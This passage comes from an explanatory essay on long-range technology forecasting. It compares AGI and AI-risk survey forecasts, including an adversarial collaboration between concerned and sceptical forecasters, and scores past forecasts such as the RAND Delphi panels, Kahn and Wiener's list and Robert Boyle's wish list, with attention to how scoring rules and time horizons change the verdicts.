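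LEAP's question also depends on whether most of the panel agrees that AGI exists. The panel could take years to recognize AGI, or could too quickly accept a system that didn't meet the definition. The institute planned LEAP as a three-year survey, so somebody would have to keep the panel going, with new members, to ask it in 2099.

A rule like this is still useful because without it people could argue indefinitely about whether AGI had arrived. But anyone who wants to know when the technology will exist has to allow for the time the judges take to agree.

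### Forecasts made in different years

The institute has also asked about AGI at several fixed deadlines. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which researchers affiliated with the institute ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts debated threats to humanity and could earn rewards for persuasive arguments. They also estimated how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The table compares their answers with those from LEAP.

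| Forecasters | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual chance up to 2050 | Annual chance, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 20.5% | 74.8% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Experts, 2022 | 45.5% | 85% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 40% | 80% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

In 2022, the superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2050 was less than half the experts', but the two groups' answers imply almost the same annual chance after 2050. They disagreed mainly about how soon AGI might arrive. The superforecasters gave it only a 1% chance by 2030, so their annual chance had to rise steeply during the following decades.

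By 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on AGI before 2100. Their median date, assuming it does, was 2047, which implies a 40% chance by 2047 (half of 80%). That is nearly twice the probability that the tournament's superforecasters gave for 2050. The two forecasts came from different people judging different events, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

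Better evidence comes from panelists who answered the same LEAP question twice, nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Forecasts of AI can therefore go out of date quickly, so when two probabilities for 2050 differ, it helps to check when each was made before looking for a deeper disagreement.

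Samotsvety Forecasting, a group that recruits forecasters with strong records, collected probabilities from eleven of its members. Their combined forecast was 32% for AGI within twenty years and 73% by 2100, which implies an annual chance of about 1.9% over the first twenty years and 1.6% for the rest of the century. Individual answers varied more for the twenty-year forecast (10% to 70%) than for 2100 (45% to 80%).

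If the same people answered both questions, whoever gave 70% within twenty years gave at most 80% by 2100. That forecaster's annual chance of AGI must therefore have fallen from about 6% in the first twenty years to less than 1% afterward. The combined forecast doesn't show that the most optimistic member expected AGI either soon or quite possibly not this century.

### From extinction to severe harm

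Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause human extinction, and neither side persuaded the other. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

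The participants mainly discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median probability fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this change had little to do with the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk after GPT-4 came out.

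The groups seem much closer in another part of the project. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But this question covers both a longer period and more outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

Rosenberg and colleagues also break down the forecasts for this wider set of outcomes by period, so readers can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the horizon.

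| Outcome and deadline | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 points | 167 |
| Severe harm by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 points | 4.6 |
| Severe harm by 2200 | 38% | 20% | 18 points | 1.9 |
| Severe harm by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |

Widening the set of outcomes accounts for most of the fall in the ratio. With the deadline still at 2100, it lowers the ratio from 167 to 4.6, because the sceptics thought AI might do serious harm without killing everyone. They even gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to people misusing AI in a way that greatly reduced human well-being. In percentage points, however, the wider question increases the disagreement, and the longer horizon reduces it.

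The figures for 2200 are sums of medians for separate periods, which is risky for the same reason as multiplying medians. Adding the sceptics' medians for all three periods gives almost 40% by 3023, as high as the concerned group's figure. But the sceptics' median probability that none of these harms would happen was 70%, which leaves only 30%. The size of the remaining gap between the groups therefore depends on which medians one uses, and with eleven people in each group, replacing one or two participants could also have changed it.

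Of the survey questions described here, these come closest to asking about the same event at fifty and two hundred years. Their deadlines, 2100 and 2200, were 77 and 177 years away in 2023. None of the surveys asked about a technological milestone at both horizons.

#### Why the groups expected different curves

For the concerned group, the annual chance of severe harm is about 0.56% up to 2100 and about 0.05% in the following century. For the sceptics, it rises from about 0.10% to 0.14% between the same two periods, then falls to 0.03% after 2200. Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 therefore adds 3 percentage points to the concerned group's forecast and 12 to the sceptics'.

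The two groups gave similar probabilities that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median was 88% among concerned participants and 90% among sceptics.

The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics argued that people would still be needed for many important tasks, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be very different "if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century".

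The displacement dates call for some caution because three of the eleven sceptics answered "never", and some expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which would make it hard to say who had displaced whom. But the dates still help explain the two curves. If AI takes control within a few decades and people come through that safely, most of the danger may be over by 2100, whereas if it takes four centuries, most of the danger will come after 2100.

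A few more years of evidence probably won't settle the disagreement between the two groups. Participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would narrow it. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, one from each group, learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of a 23-point gap.

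### When a longer horizon narrows disagreement

A longer horizon doesn't always bring forecasters together. Suppose that one gives a milestone an annual chance of 0.2% and another gives it 2%, and that both expect the chance to stay constant. (The two rates are invented.)

| Horizon | 0.2% a year | 2% a year | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 9.5% | 64% | 54 points | 6.7 |
| 200 years | 33% | 98% | 65 points | 3.0 |
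| 1,000 years | 86% | nearly 100% | 14 points | 1.2 |

The gap between the two forecasts grows until about 127 years, when it reaches 70 percentage points. It then shrinks because the more optimistic forecast is already close to 100% and can hardly rise further, while the other keeps rising. At two hundred years, the gap is still wider than at fifty.

With annual rates ten times lower, 0.02% and 0.2%, the gap between the two forecasts grows from 9 percentage points at fifty years to 29 at two hundred and 68 at a thousand. The gap doesn't start to close within that time because neither probability gets close enough to 100%.

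The ratio between the probabilities falls steadily in the first pair, but that can also be misleading. After two hundred years, one forecaster gives a 67% chance that the milestone still hasn't happened, and the other gives less than 2%. Someone planning for a future without the technology would think the two forecasters disagreed more than ever. If two groups are said to "converge" over a longer period, readers should check whether the gap, the ratio or both have shrunk.

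Forecasts with very long horizons converge only if the forecasters also agree about whether the milestone can ever happen. Ruth and Omar disagreed about that. They gave the same probability for the first fifty years, but their probabilities diverged afterwards.

### Forecasts outside AI

*Forecasting Our World in Data* collected forecasts up to a century ahead on Metaculus, a forecasting website that tracks how accurate its users are. People predicted the values of 30 measures of progress for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. The measures include the cost of sequencing a human genome, the speed of the fastest supercomputer and the number of nuclear warheads. Anyone could take part, and about twenty "Pro Forecasters", chosen from the most accurate 2% on the site, also answered twenty of the questions.

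These forecasts are for a level in a particular year, but they can still set a minimum for the probability of reaching that level by then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 40% chance that sequencing a genome will cost less than $10 in 2122. She must then give at least a 40% chance that the cost will have fallen below $10 at some point by then. The two probabilities should be close for a cost that rarely rises again, but they could be far apart for the number of warheads, since countries that get rid of warheads can build more.

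The incentives also changed with the horizon. Metaculus offered $8,000 in prizes for accurate one-year forecasts and another $8,000 for three-year ones. For 2032, 2052 and 2122, it offered $4,000 for good comments instead. This was sensible, because few forecasters would wait a century to be paid, but it meant that nobody was paid for accurate forecasts about 2122. Metaculus's written summary of 2122 is also hard to compare with other forecasts. For example, it mentions fusion's potential to power a significant part of the economy without giving a probability.

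Another question is easier to convert because it asks for a first date. Metaculus' *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019) sets the threshold at 100 years for men and women together. The combined forecast of 103 people was 25% by 2045, 50% by 2060 and 69% by the start of 2075. These figures imply an annual chance of about 2.6% from 2045 to 2060 and 3.2% from 2060 to 2075.

The form had no options after 2075, so the 31% combines people's doubts about the date and about whether any country will ever get there. The probability by 2226 is still 69% if the whole 31% means "never", but over 99% if it all means "later" and the annual chance stays at 3.2%.

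## Checking long-range forecasts against what happened

Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, but the deadlines of some older long-range forecasts have passed. A technology that missed its deadline may have been impossible, or it may only have been late. The difference mattered little to someone who only wanted to know about the year 2000, but it is crucial to a forecaster extending a fifty-year probability to two hundred years, because the probability rises only if the technology could still arrive after the first fifty.

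### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge the forecasts. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the grades, which ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average grade was 2 or better.

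The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The lowest-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright argues that this is because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. The economist John Kay makes a similar point about the Hudson Institute's forecasts. Projecting the past pace of change would have greatly overestimated progress in transport, materials and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

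Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the hundred estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading but concludes that they probably expected 90–95 of the hundred to come true. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that work out to between 17% and 83%, so they must have considered the main hundred more likely. If they had given each of the hundred a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

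Albright's middle grade, "Not Yet", was for predictions that might still come true. An average of 3 doesn't reliably identify them, because a forecast that got the top grade from half the panel and the bottom grade from the other half also averages 3. Neither Albright nor Muehlhauser reports how many of the other 55 forecasts have come true since 2000, but a new panel could count them. If all hundred were possible and had the same constant annual chance of coming true, a success rate of 45% after 33 years would rise to 66% by 2026, so about 21 of the misses should have come true by now. A much smaller number would suggest that many of them were impossible or unwanted, and that more time won't make them come true.

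### The RAND panels of 1964

Three years before Kahn and Wiener, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, asked 82 people about the next fifty years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes how six panels answered four rounds of questionnaires. Between rounds, panelists saw a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons for dissent, and could then revise their answers. This procedure, called the Delphi technique, was meant to pool expert opinion without letting the most persuasive speaker dominate.

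The next table re-dates nine of the forecasts. It is only an illustration, because the selection is informal, the outcomes are rough judgments, and a different nine could give a different result. In the first column of dates, "by" marks an item from Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in that year. The other dates in that column are the panels' medians.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome by 2026 |
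|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication | 1968 | 1969 |
| Automated libraries that find and copy material | by 1984 | 1990s |
| Automatic translation | by 1984 | 2000s |
| Permanent base on the Moon | by 1984 | not yet |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | not yet, as a source of electricity |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2020s at the earliest |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 | not yet |
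| People on Mars | by 2000 | not yet |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | 2000 or 2023 |

The last item depends on the definition. In 2000, French doctors reported treating an inherited immune disease by adding a working gene to patients' cells, but regulators didn't approve a treatment that edits a patient's existing genes until 2023.

By 2000, two or three of the nine forecasts had come true. By 2026, four or five had, depending on whether one accepts AI systems' results on IQ tests. Extending the deadline by 26 years therefore added about two successes and left at least four forecasts unfulfilled. Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts did well when they predicted cheaper and more widespread versions of existing machines, but their forecasts for translation and IQ tests, which required computers to do something new, were decades too early.

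Some of the RAND panelists also gave the year by which they were 90% confident that an event would have happened. For events expected by 2000, that year was typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% year. If the annual chance were constant, it would be 3.3 times as far away. The 1.8 ratio matches the earlier curve in which the annual chance grows in proportion to time, so the panelists expected each technology to arrive within a fairly narrow window.

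That confidence looks misplaced for the milestones that still haven't been reached. The panel's median date for fusion power was 22 years away. On the rising curve, fusion had less than a 1% chance of taking longer than the 62 years that have now passed, and the Moon base and weather control each had less than a 2% chance. With the same median date but a constant annual chance, fusion would have had a 14% chance of taking this long. The ratio of 1.8 describes typical answers and may not fit these items, but the comparison suggests that the panelists' bigger mistake was overestimating how precisely they knew the dates.

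The panelists also disagreed more the further away the median date was. For an event with a median date of 2000, a quarter of them typically gave a date before 1988 and another quarter a date after 2024.

### Scoring the date instead of the deadline

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) report the lowest success rate in this literature in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports a similar result from a related study that Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, prepared for the US Defense Department in 2012. In that study, methods based on quantitative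 trends predicted timing better than opinion did.

Fye and colleagues found that about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those eleven or more years ahead (cited in Kott and Perconti, 2018, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*). A forecast counted as successful if the actual wait was within 30% of the predicted wait. For example, a technology forecast for twenty years ahead had to arrive between years 14 and 26.

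The 14% is therefore not the share of technologies that had arrived by their deadlines, and even a forecaster with perfectly calibrated probabilities would fail this test most of the time. If she always names the median date, only 21% of the events will fall inside the window when the annual chance is constant, and 40% when it grows in proportion to time. The real forecasters still did worse than either figure at longer horizons, but 14% is much less alarming when compared with 21% than with 100%.

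These results also cover timespans well short of fifty years. Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues removed forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti got a much better result with longer horizons. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five publications dated 1991–2000, including a magazine article and a war novel. At least four scientists from a group of ten senior US Army scientists rated how true each forecast was, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, much the same division that Albright had found.

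The scoring was generous in several ways. A technology counted if anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, whether or not an army used it. Kott and Perconti removed statements that were too vague to assess, and they turned "possible, if research succeeds" into a plain prediction. Their sources also disagreed on some questions. One expected laser weapons on aircraft and another expected none, so the list was likely to contain a correct forecast whatever happened. However, the assessors had finished by 2018, which made the scoring stricter by giving the technologies two fewer years to appear.

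Kott and Perconti's study comes closest to examining what happened to the forecasts that missed. Besides scoring each forecast, they checked whether it concerned a field that had advanced significantly and that people were still funding. Of the 81 forecasts, 72 passed this test and nine failed. Fifteen forecasts had scored below 0.5, so at least six of those passed the test and might only have been late. Active research doesn't mean that a technology will arrive, though, and fusion would have passed the same test in every decade since the 1950s.

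There is little other evidence at this range. Kott and Perconti mention a study of 18 scenarios for mental health care, written in 1981 and checked in 2011, of which 13 turned out as predicted. Nine of the 18 predicted that something would not happen, which is usually easier to get right.

### Robert Boyle's wish list

No scored forecasts cover two centuries. The closest substitute is the chemist Robert Boyle's list, written in the 1660s, of what he hoped science would achieve. The Royal Society's *What scientists want* (2010) gives all 24 items, from "The Prolongation of Life" to "Varnishes perfumable by Rubbing". The table shows roughly what existed fifty and two hundred years later for ten of the clearer items. As with the RAND table, the selection and verdicts are informal.

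| Boyle's wish | About 1715 | About 1865 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | no | balloons and brief glides | yes |
| Working freely under water for long periods | only in diving bells | in suits, with air pumped from above | yes |
| A reliable way of finding longitude | not at sea | yes | yes |
| Strong drugs to relieve pain | yes (opium) | yes | yes |
| Light, extremely hard armour | no | no | yes |
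| Varnish that smells when rubbed | no | no | yes |
| Turning one metal into another | no | no | in tiny, very expensive amounts |
| An unsinkable ship | no | no | no |
| Swimming like a fish through training alone | no | no | no |
| Growing to gigantic size | no | no | no |

Of the ten wishes from Boyle's list, only pain relief had been fully achieved by 1715, and opium was already in use before he wrote the list. By 1865, the longitude wish had also been achieved, and flight and diving had been partly achieved. Six of the ten exist today, but four of those six took more than two hundred years. A forecaster in the 1660s would have been right to give most of these wishes a low probability of being achieved within fifty years.

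Treating these counts as a base rate would be a mistake. People remember Boyle's list because so much of it came true, while other hopeful lists of the period are known only to historians, if they survive at all. Collections of waiting times have the same selection problem. The Royal Society's *Robert Boyle's astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010) calls the items "forecasts", but Boyle attached no dates or probabilities to them. *Boyle's second list* (Ferlier, 2018) says that he largely copied them from Francis Bacon, who died in 1626, so one could reasonably measure the waiting times from forty years earlier.

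Modern readers also decide which items to count and how to interpret them. Nautilus' *Has Science Realized This 350-Year-Old Alchemist’s Wish List?* (2015) compares eight of the 24 items with modern science. A blog post, *A wishlist of scientific breakthroughs by Robert Boyle*, claims that people have achieved almost everything on the list in some way. The Royal Society counts organ transplants as fulfilling Boyle's hope of curing diseases "by Transplantation", but in his time the word could also mean moving a disease from a patient into an animal or plant, which nobody has done.

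### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters have also predicted that technologies would arrive much later than they did. In a famous example, an editorial usually attributed to *The New York Times* of October 1903 suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that December. The writer may have been exaggerating for effect, but probably did not expect flight within the year.

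Gordon and Helmer's RAND study included newspapers reproduced at home by remote transmission in its picture of 2100, but not in its picture of 2000. By the late 1990s, many people could print a newspaper's articles from its website. The study's forecast of world population in 2000 was 5.1 billion, about a billion too low.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change. Studies that start from a list of forecasts miss the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider such omissions as serious as false predictions but did not try to count them.

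### How scoring rules change the verdict

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued that the record of past futurists looked acceptable. He relied on a scoring of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and considered the results mixed but too good to dismiss long-range forecasting as hopeless. The software engineer Dan Luu reached a far more negative conclusion after going through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He put the accuracy of the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%.

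Karnofsky and Luu looked mostly at different people, so they could both be right about the people they studied. But even a single list can get very different scores. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy. They count 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and include another 12 that were off by only a year or two. Luu scored the same list and got his 7%. Strictness about dates can't explain much of the difference, since the 12 near misses account for only 8 percentage points. Most of it must come from different judgments about what Kurzweil's words meant and whether his predictions came true.

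A forecaster's success rate can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose that of 100 predictions, 20 came true on time, 15 came true late, 15 were partly right, 30 were wrong and 20 were too vague to judge. Counting only those that came true on time gives a success rate of 20%. Excluding the vague predictions raises it to 25%, counting the late ones as well raises it to 44%, and giving full credit to the partly right ones raises it to 63%. None of these rules is dishonest, but a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell which one the scorer used.

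Luu's strict scoring makes sense for judging whether to trust a futurist's dates. But it treats "late" and "never" alike, which omits information needed to judge whether futurists can recognise technologies that will eventually exist. For comparing timespans of fifty and two hundred years, it would be most useful to report the 15 late arrivals separately.

Self-assessment can also inflate accuracy figures. The futurist Andy Hines writes that he, his colleagues and the editor Ed Cornish were about 67% accurate, and that Kurzweil claimed to be exactly right 78% of the time. Hines admits that the much lower figure from Albright's independent panel was "a little cold water" in his face.

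Luu also found that accurate forecasters knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes, while poor ones applied a few big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to everything. This is plausible, but he picked most of the accurate forecasters from memory because he already thought their records were decent. Wise found that specific expertise made no difference to accuracy, and general technical expertise made little, if any.

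### Why the record is hard to learn from

The economist Bryan Caplan has the only perfect score in Luu's comparison, mainly because he made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made rash ones. An accuracy rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) lists this problem as one of seven reasons we have learned so little from past forecasts. Hardly any old study compared the experts with a baseline, such as a poll of ordinary educated people or a simple extension of past trends.

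Vague wording is probably the most basic obstacle to checking a forecast. In 1964, one forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. In 1980, one forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources gave figures for other years, so someone had to estimate the number for 2000.

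If a forecast is stated precisely, it is easy to measure how early or late it was. In 1972, somebody predicted that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast missed its deadline, but only by five years, 33 years after it was made. Few technological forecasts are precise enough to check this way.

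Past forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Without them, we can't tell whether someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated, having given each a 50% chance, or very overconfident, having given each 90%. Forecasters had little reason to be careful, since even the most prominent studies Muehlhauser found had no apparent plan to check the results. Because nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random, a method may look successful only because it attracted better forecasters or easier questions.

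Finally, he questions whether old results apply to people forecasting today, who may ask different kinds of questions and have had training in judging probabilities. The political forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored after 25 years avoid several of these problems, but they concerned borders and nuclear weapons, not technology in general.

To improve the evidence, Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) to check at least 400 old long-term forecasts and test which of their features were associated with accuracy. He found these results hard to learn from too, partly for the same reasons. The original forecasts were vague and lacked probabilities, which a larger sample could not fix.

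### Testing a two-century forecast early

Nobody who makes a forecast for 2226 will be there to see it scored, but parts of it can fail much sooner.

#### Intermediate deadlines

A forecaster can publish probabilities for the next five, ten and twenty-five years along with the distant one, so that people can check the forecast sooner. Kurzweil's longevity forecasts show how informative such checks can be. In 2001, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. According to Luu, the real increase was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. The starting figure was wrong, and by 2006 anyone could have checked whether the increase was speeding up as the forecast required. By 2016, Kurzweil expected the same threshold in 2029. His date had moved back 18 years in 15 years, which put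 the threshold further away than it had been in his 2001 forecast.

A forecaster learns very little from checking a single unlikely milestone at an early deadline. On all five of the earlier curves, there was a 90% chance that nothing would happen in the first fifty years. She learns more by covering many milestones at once. If she gives each of 200 milestones a 10% chance within ten years, about 20 should happen. If only three do, she was probably too optimistic, although a war or a depression could have delayed them all. A good result would support her ten-year forecasts, but it wouldn't show that the rest of the curve was right.

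Checking a long-range forecast also requires someone who cares about the result. Ferlier describes a second, more practical list by Boyle that includes "Recompense for Approximations", or rewards for inventors who got part of the way. Prizes for accurate forecasts at the early deadlines would work similarly for long-range forecasting, because the winners could collect them while still alive.

#### Prerequisite events

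A distant milestone usually depends on something that should happen much earlier. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a landing on Titan by 2226 at 34%. She thinks the landing depends heavily on whether a crew has lived in deep space for three years without fresh supplies by 2060, and she gives that a 60% chance. If it happens, she will raise her forecast for the landing to 50%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 10%. These figures are consistent because 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%.

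In 2060 people can score her 60% estimate, and her forecast will change to either 50% or 10%. Those two conditional probabilities will still be untested, but she will have said in advance what the evidence means, so a failure will be harder to explain away.

Choosing the prerequisite takes some care. If almost everyone expects it to happen, they will learn little when it does, and if a landing could succeed without it, its absence is only weak evidence against a landing. The participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk discovered that good prerequisites can be surprisingly hard to find.

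#### Consistency over time

A forecaster can also check her forecast today by considering what she expects to forecast later. Her present forecast should equal the average of her possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If that average is lower than her present forecast, she should lower her forecast now.

For example, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance that people land on Titan by 2076 and a 34% chance that they do by 2226 should raise the second figure to 100% if they land by 2076 and lower it to about 27% if they don't, unless other evidence has changed her mind. If 27% seems too low to her, she has to revise today's figures, as in the earlier example of 30% and 35%.
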